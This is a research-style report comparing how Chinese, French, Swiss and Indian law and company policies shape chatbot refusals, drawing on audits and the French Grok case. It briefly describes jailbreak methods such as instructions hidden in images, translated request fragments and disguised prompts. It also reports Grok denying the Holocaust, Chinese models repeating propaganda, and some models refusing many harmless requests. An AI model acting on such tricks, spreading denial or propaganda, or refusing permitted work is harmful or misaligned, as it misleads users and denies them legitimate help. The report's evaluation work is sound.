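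DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so it may partly record what Chinese companies were already doing. It is also less binding than its refusal rates make it seem. The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) classes the standard as recommended, and the rates come from an appendix of reference methods. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

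### From filing to refusal

The standard matters mainly because its stated uses include filing and registration, which companies can't easily avoid. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

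The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the regulator made companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for testing. The models had to answer questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said the tests took months.

The regulator also enforces the rules after filing. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the regulator's account of a campaign that began in April 2025. According to that account, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

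Developers comply mainly by training the model to follow core socialist values and by adding a keyword filter for sensitive names and topics, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. Either method could prevent an answer to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The law would be a reason for both, but the user may see only an apology.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

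Pan and Xu tested whether models behave as expected under these rules. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that had been censored on social media. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, in up to 100 separate conversations. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

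When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Some of the Chinese models' answers were also badly wrong. The researchers rated about 22% of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts, compared with about 8% of Baichuan's and ChatGLM's and 6% to 10% of the non-Chinese models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Others disputed the question or left out the essential point, such as the Great Firewall in an answer about internet censorship.

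Not every error is censorship, since a model may lack information about an obscure dissident. Baichuan refused most often and was among the most accurate of the Chinese models, so refusal rate or accuracy alone can be misleading.

To check whether Chinese models refuse more often whatever the subject, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people in China can discuss or that official sources cover. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain most of the overall gap.

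Training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Censors have removed the sensitive events from the Chinese web, so a model trained on what is left would also do worst on questions about them. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the test in English. Models generally refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. This weakens the training-text explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a developer's Chinese training text could still affect its model's English answers.

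The timing is also consistent with the law having an effect. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. But its more academic background could also explain its low refusal rate.

Pan and Xu warn that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Later evidence supports their caution, at least for the content of answers. Waight and colleagues showed that state media in training text can shift a model's answers without any legal order to the developer. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about Xinjiang. The model answered "no" or denied that camps existed in 69 of 70 Chinese-language answers, but never in the 10 French and English ones. Chinese rules don't directly explain this result, but state control of Chinese text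 might.

Law is still the better explanation for refusals by Chinese companies' models. The standard requires developers to build a bank of political questions that their models should refuse, and the refusals are concentrated on such questions.

### Measurements from autumn 2026

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested six newer models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 hand-picked questions about subjects sensitive in China. It published the results on 28 September, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Its grading system rated between 17% and 41% of the models' answers as balanced. In the other answers, the models repeated the official position, avoided the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

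Aleph Alpha found that 92% of Mistral Small's answers were balanced, compared with 70% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The American model was closer to the French one than to any of the Chinese models, but a large minority of its answers also fell short of Aleph Alpha's standard. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers.

Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it benefits if customers distrust Chinese models. Jarvis AI notes this interest and adds that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers for others to check. The choice of questions matters as much as the grading, because questions chosen for being sensitive in China will produce a much lower score than ordinary use would.

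Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published its own test on 12 October. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes the test, which put hundreds of open-ended questions in several languages to Chinese, American and other models. An answer counted as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. The last criterion builds a political viewpoint into the scale.

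Vals AI benefits from demand for evaluations, but it has a less obvious reason than Aleph Alpha to want Chinese models to do badly. The two companies' results on refusals agree. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. A study that counted only refusals would therefore find clear signs of Chinese law in DeepSeek but might miss them in most of its Chinese competitors.

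The results also depended on how the models were tested. Chinese models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and telling models they were working for a US company generally reduced the lean towards China. When Vals AI required yes-or-no answers, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer was expected.

### Different developers under the same law

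Some Chinese models criticise the government openly. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. DeepSeek and Zhipu are subject to the same Measures, so the law alone cannot explain why DeepSeek's models often refuse political questions while Zhipu's model answered this one.

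However, a single answer is weak evidence of how Zhipu's models behave in general. Lingua Sinica found that the earlier GLM-4.7 consistently failed to answer questions on subjects sensitive to the government, though it gave detailed advice about typhoons and tourist attractions. In Mendès France's test, a GLM model offered through Mistral responded with propaganda or a refusal 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% of the time in English. Zhipu may have loosened its restrictions between versions, or Vals AI may have asked a question that this model happened to answer freely.

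Zhipu may also have broken no rule. The Measures restrict what it offers to the public in mainland China, and they don't obviously cover an answer in English to a testing company abroad. A developer could run a cautious service at home and release a more open model elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' country-swapping experiment, models from different Chinese developers also differed widely, especially in how they treated requests to organise other people.

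The standard leaves room for such differences because companies build their own question banks within its categories. A cautious company might list any question about human rights as one to refuse, while another might list only calls to overthrow the government. There is no public list of forbidden questions, so companies have to guess what the regulator will allow.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

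Some of this caution is in the weights. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), Alibaba's freely available Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. People have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. An American company that uses Qwen gets these limits with the weights, even though the Measures don't oblige it to keep them in a product for American customers.

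In tests described in its report *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Ozerov reports that some modified versions of Qwen lean less towards official positions than the original model, although the original's lean still appears at times.

Hosted services add further restrictions. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes DeepSeek's chatbot erasing an answer already on the screen when a banned name appeared. A model cannot delete text it has produced, so a separate filter must have done this. On Ernie Bot, certain prompts triggered a message suggesting a change of topic, and the service then deleted the conversation. Pan and Xu saw this in manual tests, but their main results come from APIs and exclude both this behavior and possible account suspensions. Their refusal rates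 may therefore understate what a user in China experiences.

The balance between training and filtering differs by company. In 2024, ChinaTalk found that Qwen answered differently on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, than on its Chinese platform, while DeepSeek's answers did not differ. Much of Qwen's restriction may have come from filtering in the service rather than from training, although the two sites may also have used different versions or settings. The result is too old to describe either company's current models.

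### Weapons, self-harm, hate and sexual content

The political rules can affect answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that Kimi switched to Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics abroad, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The topic mattered more than the country. Liu and colleagues found that the country mattered a great deal, but they counted refusals of practical requests, while CEIAS examined the content of answers.

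Outside politics, DeepSeek and Qwen look much more like American models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, refused all of the non-political harmful requests, and the American models refused nearly all of them. The result combines different kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether the models agree on a particular kind, such as sexual content. Chinese rules give companies a reason to refuse many of the same requests, as the table shows.

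| Request | Chinese rules | American companies' rules | What a refusal would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a nerve agent | No separate entry for weapons among the 31 risks, but terrorism and other illegal content are included | Widely forbidden | Cannot separate law from industry practice |
| Encouragement to commit suicide | General duty not to endanger health, and an explicit ban for companion chatbots | Widely forbidden | Cannot separate them |
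| Incitement against an ethnic group | Banned as ethnic hatred | Forbidden by most, with different wording | Cannot separate them |
| An explicit story about two fictional adults | Bans on obscenity and pornography | Anthropic and Google forbid it, OpenAI and SpaceXSI do not | Law is sufficient, but so is the stricter American practice |
| An insulting joke about people from one province | Listed as regional discrimination | Region is rarely a protected trait | Chinese rules are the likelier source |

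The standard gives developers less incentive to make models refuse questions about weapons than questions about politics. The bank of questions to refuse only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, which include political content and discrimination, so a company could build it without any questions about making a pathogen. This might help explain why DeepSeek V3.2 so rarely refused dangerous biology requests in Weidener and colleagues' audit, but Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3, which were not developed under a Chinese standard, refused just as rarely.

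Self-harm is also outside those 17 risks, although the test of the model's answers must cover harm to people's physical or mental health. A more specific rule, in force since 15 July 2026, forbids human-like companion chatbots from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) explains that the rules cover "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance and education, so they may not apply when someone asks a general assistant about suicide methods in ordinary use. American companies also restrict self-harm content, so a refusal from DeepSeek would not be evidence of borrowing from them.

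Sexual content is a slightly better test. American companies' rules on it differ, so a refusal by Qwen could not show that Alibaba had adopted a common American rule. If a downloaded version of Qwen wrote a sexual story and the hosted service in China refused, the restriction would probably come from the service, and Chinese law would be the obvious reason for it.

Discrimination is the clearest test because the lists of protected groups differ. The Measures name region, occupation, age and health alongside race, faith and sex. DeepSeek's 2023 user agreement also protected people by region and occupation, which suggests that its lawyers took those categories from Chinese law. Anthropic and Mistral list sexual orientation and caste. The Chinese standard names neither, although it has a catch-all entry for other discrimination. A model that refused jokes about people from Henan or about lawyers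 but wrote equally insulting ones about gay people would be following the Chinese list more closely than the American one.

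## France: Mistral and European speech law

Mistral's models often refuse less than American ones. In the 2025 audit by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3.1 accepted 95% of the requests, more than the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A French developer guided by its own law should build models that refuse more than American ones, because France and Germany punish some speech that the United States protects.

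That audit excluded illegal requests, so illegality can't explain the refusals it recorded. A Facebook post about Marine Le Pen's election ban is legal in both France and the United States, so French law gave Mistral no reason to decline the request. No French or German regulator requires a model to refuse 95% of a bank of political questions, as the Chinese rules do, and the main European speech offences apply to people who publish material.

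### Whom the laws bind

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French press law of 1881, denial | Publicly contesting Nazi crimes against humanity, or denying or trivialising similar crimes for which a court has convicted someone | Whoever makes the statement public, sometimes the publisher | In force since 1990, wider since 2017 |
| French press law of 1881, incitement | Publicly inciting hatred, discrimination or violence against a group | Whoever makes the statement public, sometimes the publisher | In force |
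| German Criminal Code, section 130 | Inciting hatred; publicly denying the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace | Speakers and distributors | In force, with an explicit denial clause since 1994 |
| German Criminal Code, section 86a | Publicly using or distributing Nazi symbols | Users and distributors of the symbols | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Handling reports of illegal content; risk assessments for the largest services | Hosting services, platforms and search engines | Fully applicable since February 2024 |
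| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright and a summary of training data; risk assessments for the most powerful models | Model makers | Applies since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | A voluntary way to meet the Act's duties | Companies that sign, including Mistral | Published in July 2025 |

If a user in Lyon asks Mistral's chatbot for an essay arguing that the gas chambers never existed and then posts it online, the user has made the denial public and may face prosecution. Mistral's liability is much less certain, because both countries' denial offences require the denial to be public and the chatbot gave its answer to one person. Mistral may have good reasons to refuse anyway, but neither statute clearly requires it to.

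The German ban on Nazi symbols has exceptions for art, research, teaching and news reporting. An image generator that refused every swastika would therefore refuse one to a history teacher in Hamburg who could legally use it in class.

The Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal speech to national law and other EU law, and regulates how platforms deal with reports of it. It therefore matters more for X, where Grok's answers appear in public, than for a model that Mistral offers for download. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a chatbot with its own website.

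The AI Act regulates model makers directly, but it doesn't list opinions that models must decline to express. It also exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the most powerful models and covers four risks, which are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, as Mistral did, so any refusals it causes should make French and American models more alike.

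### The French case over Grok

A criminal case in Paris could clarify whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot publishes. In November 2025, Grok wrote in a French post on X that the Auschwitz gas chambers were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" rather than mass killing. The prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X and planned to analyse how the AI worked, according to the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying comments"*. PBS reports that the investigation began after a French lawmaker complained about biased algorithms on X.

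Grok later corrected its reply, citing evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people. Newsday reports that when the Associated Press then asked it about Auschwitz, its answers appeared accurate. Grok could therefore stop denying the Holocaust without refusing to answer questions about it.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, had filed a complaint for denial over the post (LDH, *Perquisition dans les locaux de X*, 2026). In February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices, and the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences.

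Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office said it had opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated.

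Sources differ on the suspected offence. The February statement lists denial itself, while Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, describes complicity in denial by Grok. Newsday mentions both. Complicity normally requires someone else to have committed the main offence, and a court cannot convict a chatbot. The judges may therefore have to decide whether to attribute the post to the company that trained the model, the platform that published the post or the user who prompted it.

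As of May 2026 no court had decided that question, so the case had not established that a chatbot's developer is liable for denial. Even a conviction might not settle the matter for Mistral, because Grok posts answers publicly from its account on X, whereas Mistral's chatbot normally answers one user in private. But a conviction would give every company with French users a reason to be careful.

### What Mistral's policy forbids

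Mistral's written rules include a European-looking ban on denial, but they do not simply copy French law. Its November 2025 usage policy begins with three principles: technology should be "as neutral as possible", users should have controls adapted to their own priorities, and Mistral should be open about its models, policies and enforcement.

This neutrality is limited, since the same policy prohibits harmful conspiracy theories and unqualified professional advice, including "any form of health-related guidance". A yoga teacher without medical training might break the policy by using Mistral's chatbot to write health tips for a class. "Neutral" seems to describe an aim for the technology, while the company still decides which uses are unacceptable.

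Mistral's rule on hate and discrimination covers "revisionism or denialism", particularly about documented events "such as the Holocaust or other genocides". This wording includes both the genocide in Rwanda and the Armenian genocide. French law punishes denial of a genocide other than the Holocaust only if a court has convicted someone of that genocide, a condition that the genocide in Rwanda meets but the Armenian genocide does not. In 2012, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have made denying the Armenian genocide a crime.

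The policy also applies to drafts that users never publish. Read literally, "revisionism" could even cover ordinary historical work, since historians use the word for any substantial reinterpretation of the past. A company that only wanted to keep its users within French law could have written a much narrower clause.

The list of protected characteristics in Mistral's hate rule also departs from French law. Seven of the eight have close counterparts in the French incitement offence. The statute does not name the eighth, caste, although its reference to "origin" might cover it. Mistral's list also leaves out gender identity, which the statute names.

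The policy's scope may matter more than its wording. It covers Mistral's own chatbot and developer platform, but not its open models or products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) likewise require business customers to follow the policy when they use Mistral's infrastructure. A hospital in Lille that runs a Mistral model on its own servers is therefore not bound by the policy's denial clause, but its staff must still follow French law.

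Mistral has since updated the policy, in a version dated 11 June 2026. The chatbot's name changed from Le Chat to Vibe, and complaints now go through a web form, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Mistral also replaced a promise to "investigate promptly" with one to take necessary measures "as soon as possible". In September it removed the stray word "Copy" from a menu, and ConductAtlas found no change to the scope or the substantive rules.

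A version that ConductAtlas captured on 11 September also bans creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities, bans that were not in the November text. None of the recorded changes concerns denial, caste or open models, so those clauses are very probably still in force.

### How often Mistral's models refuse

Tests on plainly harmful requests suggest that Mistral's openness is only partly a matter of principle. Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, completely refused about 20% of Yadav and colleagues' political requests and objected to another 20% while still giving some help. Yadav and colleagues think its low refusal rate is probably due to a lack of explicit safety tuning.

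Mixtral's compliance also varied little with the country a request concerned. On the compliance scale that Yadav and colleagues used, it scored 0.94 for requests about the United States, 0.91 for France and 0.89 for China. If French law or political sensitivities had shaped its refusals, its score for France should have stood out more.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares seven open models on 1,400 test requests in each of 12 European languages, including French and German. Mistral Nemo, from July 2024, had the highest rate of unsafe answers, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never exceeded 2%.

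Even in this European test, the researchers defined harm largely by the 14 categories of Llama Guard, which was made by the American company Meta. The American model, gpt-oss-20b, could also suit European users poorly, because it almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user had chosen.

In 2025, Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security services, tested Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that can interpret images, with 500 prompts. It reported that the models were 60 times more prone than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child sexual exploitation content (Davies, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). They were also 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

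The ratios do not show how often the Mistral models failed, and a ratio can be very large when the comparison models almost never fail. Enkrypt also attributed the harmful answers to instructions hidden in image files, so the test measured resistance to that trick as well as willingness to help with an ordinary request.

Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report. It said it was working on such tests with Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children. Thorn said it was not doing such testing with Mistral at the time, although the two were in discussions. France, the United States and Mistral's policy all forbid child sexual abuse material, so a difference in speech norms cannot explain these failures.

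Mistral Small 4, released in 2026, refuses most harmful requests, but fewer than three competing models. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 190 harmful requests to the four models in October. In English, Mistral's model refused 88.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 95.8%, DeepSeek 97.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 99.5%. Mistral's model did not refuse 22 of the requests, compared with one for GPT-5.4-mini.

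Zhou and colleagues then translated parts of each request into Chinese or Spanish. Across the nine language combinations, Mistral's refusal rate ranged from 73.7% to 88.4%, while OpenAI's stayed above 97%. Mistral's model refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful part was in Spanish than when only the instruction (such as "write a script") was in Spanish. Uneven safety training across languages could explain this, but the researchers did not test that explanation or include French.

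MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports a more favourable result for the model when combined with a filter on its answers. The combination was graded "Very Good" in French, meaning it gave fewer than half as many violating answers as the small models used for comparison. This shows that a customer can build a cautious French service with Mistral's model, but not how cautious the model is without the filter.

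### The missing test of Holocaust denial

No published study appears to have compared how Mistral's models and their American and Chinese competitors respond to a request for a Holocaust denial essay. Such a study would test the effect of European law more directly than any of these audits.

The closest study is *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which compares models' answers about 500 contested historical events in 45 countries with a factual and a revisionist account of each. Under neutral prompts, the models gave revisionist answers 10.6% to 31.6% of the time. When the researchers explicitly asked for revisionism, the rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%, in every model family they tested.

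Models most often failed by softening or omitting the worst facts, which a count of refusals would miss. But high failure rates across 500 events do not show how models would respond to questions about Auschwitz, because developers know that Holocaust denial is a likely test and may have trained for it specifically.

Researchers could test whether Mistral has built a European speech rule into its model by sending the same request for Holocaust denial, in French, German and English, to a downloaded Mistral model, Mistral's own chatbot and several American models. If only Mistral's chatbot refused, the cause would probably be a service filter or system prompt. If the downloaded model also refused, but still wrote offensive material that is lawful, that would be better evidence that the rule is in the model itself.

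### Apertus, a second European case

Apertus is an open-weight model from Swiss public research institutions, including ETH Zurich. Switzerland is outside the EU but also punishes genocide denial. If European speech norms determined refusals, Apertus and Mistral's models should behave somewhat alike and stay fairly steady between versions.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared three versions of Apertus with American and Chinese open models. The ETH Zurich researchers translated 200 harmful English requests into many other languages and made harmless versions by replacing the dangerous parts. They did not test a Mistral model.

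| Model | Country | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, September 2025 | Switzerland | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Switzerland | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Switzerland | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
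| gpt-oss-20b | United States | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | China | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The older Apertus models answered harmful English requests at a rate between those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The newer version answered none of them but refused a quarter of the harmless requests, making it similar to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A change in training is a much more likely explanation than a change in Swiss norms over so short a period.

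The figures for refusals of harmless requests are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The newer Apertus also remained easy to trick, answering 24.6% of the harmful requests when Neuwinger and colleagues disguised them with common methods for getting around safety training.

This European test also used American tools. Google's Gemma helped write the requests, and an OpenAI safety model judged the answers. A Swiss team that trained Apertus to do well on such a test would be moving it towards a largely American standard.

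### A European norm, user control or less safety training

The evidence for a distinct European norm comes mostly from written policies. Mistral is the only one of the eight large developers with an explicit rule against genocide denial, but nobody seems to have measured whether its models follow it. Mistral's models and the newer Apertus also don't share a European pattern of refusal, since Apertus is cautious about other harmful requests while Mistral's models are comparatively permissive.

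A commercial preference for user control fits more of the evidence. Mistral promises neutrality and adjustable controls, sells moderation separately, and does not apply its usage policy to customers who run its models themselves. Such a company has little reason to make its model refuse to write a lawful post about Marine Le Pen. A bank that wants a more cautious chatbot can add its own filter.

However, user control does not justify answers that Mistral itself forbids. Less safety training better explains the Pixtral failures and Mistral Small 4's lower refusal rate on harmful requests. Mistral's models from 2024 to 2026 came last or did badly in several tests, but the tests used different prompts, so they don't show whether Mistral is catching up. Llama 3.3's results in the Swiss comparison show that an American developer can have similar weaknesses.

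Outsiders can't easily check how much safety training Mistral does. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that rates companies' openness, gave Mistral Medium 3 zero on every question about its training data. Mistral did not disclose the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples or the models it used to generate data. This seems inconsistent with the policy's principle of transparency.

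User control and light safety training may also go together, since a company that expects customers to add filters has less reason to spend money on training its models to refuse. Future models could help separate the two explanations. If Mistral's models begin to refuse nearly everything its own policy forbids but still write lawful political posts, their openness on politics is probably deliberate. If they begin to refuse the political posts too, a lack of safety training was probably the main reason they accepted so many in 2025.

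## India: government pressure and the sovereign models

India's government reacted within days when Google's Gemini gave an unwelcome answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi in early 2024. It had much less law to rely on than France has in its investigation of Grok, which is based on a criminal statute.

A user asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist" (Sahay, *Under-Testing AI Models*, 2024). A screenshot appeared on X. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it violated India's criminal law and its rules for internet companies.

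On 1 March, with a national election approaching, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory. It told companies to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, as LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India* reports. Companies also had to warn users about possible errors, ensure their systems did not threaten the electoral process, and report back within 15 days.

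The advisory did not define "unreliable". Every chatbot makes mistakes, so a literal reading would have required permission for all of them. Startups protested that this could put them out of business. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms", although the text made no such distinction. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the American company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

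On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, describes this as a return to self-regulation, with a continued warning about deepfakes. The ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat (Mondaq, *AI in the Spotlight*). Only ShareChat is Indian. The list did not include OpenAI or Krutrim, an Indian company whose new chatbot had also been making up facts. The Internet Governance Project notes that Krutrim's errors attracted much less attention than Gemini's.

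### Why an advisory without legal force can matter

Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. Companies take them seriously mainly because of the "safe harbour" in section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content if they exercise due diligence.

An intermediary is, roughly, a company that handles electronic records on someone else's behalf (Khaitan & Co, *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*). YouTube fits this description well, but Gemini fits it less well because it composes its own answers. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that a chatbot's status depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs (news agency ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026).

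Google has reason to be careful whether or not Gemini is an intermediary. If it is, Google has to follow the intermediary rules to keep its safe harbour. If it isn't, Google has no safe harbour for Gemini's answers and may be responsible for them as its own statements. A cautious lawyer could therefore recommend that Gemini say less about Modi. Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control* describes platforms following such advisories to manage risk, even though no rule made compliance a condition of safe harbour.

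Soon afterwards, on 12 March 2024, Google announced limits on the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. The timing suggests that Indian officials' anger had an effect, but Google had already announced similar limits for the US election in December 2023. The limits in India may therefore reflect the American company's existing election policy, a reaction to the Indian government, or both.

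### Indian rules since 2024

The government has two main ways to get online content removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it order blocking on specified grounds, such as public order and the sovereignty of India. Under section 79, it can notify a platform that content is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the content up. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes the Sahyog portal, which a Home Ministry body set up, as a contentious part of this system. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) includes the criticism that the simpler section 79 route lacks hearings, independent review and public disclosure.

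Both powers are better suited to social media posts than to chatbot answers. An official can ask X to remove a screenshot of Gemini's answer, but the answer itself appears in a private conversation, and the model may word it differently next time.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 did little to change this. They are voluntary and rely mostly on existing law, so they have no equivalent of the Chinese standard's banks of questions that a model must refuse.

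India's binding rules on AI content concern synthetic media. The ministry announced them on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Platforms must label AI-generated material and prevent anyone from removing the label, according to News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026). They have three hours to take down unlawful content after an official notice or court order, down from 36. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that they must also try to detect such material themselves.

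The definition covers audio, images and video that look or sound real (Insights on India's *IT Rules Amendment 2026* (2026)). It includes a fake video of Modi announcing a curfew, but not a chatbot's written answer about whether Modi is a fascist. The rules give developers a reason to restrict voice cloning and image generation, but they don't explain why a model would refuse to write a political essay.

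A draft from March 2026 could matter more for text. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) proposes a new Rule 3(4), which would make obeying the ministry's advisories, directions and guidelines part of an intermediary's due diligence. Under the existing rules, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). If the new rule is adopted, an advisory like the one of 1 March 2024 would be much harder to ignore.

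The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the Act does not provide for binding instruments of this kind (ThePrint). The law firm JSA (2026) notes that directions would have to be consistent with the Act, so a company could challenge one that went beyond it. In August an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

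The ministry has kept issuing advisories. During protests in October 2026, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). In December it asked them to tell affected users about government takedown notices, though not about blocking orders under section 69A (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026). The December advisory shows that official pressure is not always for removing more content.

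### How Sarvam made its models

India also funds sovereign models so that it does not depend on foreign AI. The best documented come from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company. It is one of 12 organisations that the government selected to build models under its IndiaAI Mission, and it has government support worth 2.47 billion rupees in money and computing power, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026).

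Sarvam released Sarvam-M in May 2025. The "M" stands for Mistral, whose 24-billion-parameter base model it started from, so any habits it inherited at that stage would have been French. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* reports that, for the later training, the company collected 11.5 million prompts from public datasets and reduced them to 3.7 million. It then compared answers from Meta's Llama and two DeepSeek models, and found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best answers in Indian languages.

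Some of the generated answers had a political slant. One prompt asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 US midterm elections and redrawn districts in their favour. The answer was a statement about China's principle of non-interference in other countries' affairs. It probably came from DeepSeek-R1, and if Sarvam had left it in, its model might have learned to answer such questions with the Chinese government's stock response.

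Sarvam used Llama, an American model, to look for bias about political entities, ideologies, regions, cultural groups, nationalities and races. The list did not mention caste or religion, though "cultural groups" might cover both. Llama flagged about 0.5% of the examples. Sarvam replaced the answers in those examples using R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 modified by the American company Perplexity, and prompts that asked for a particular cultural tone.

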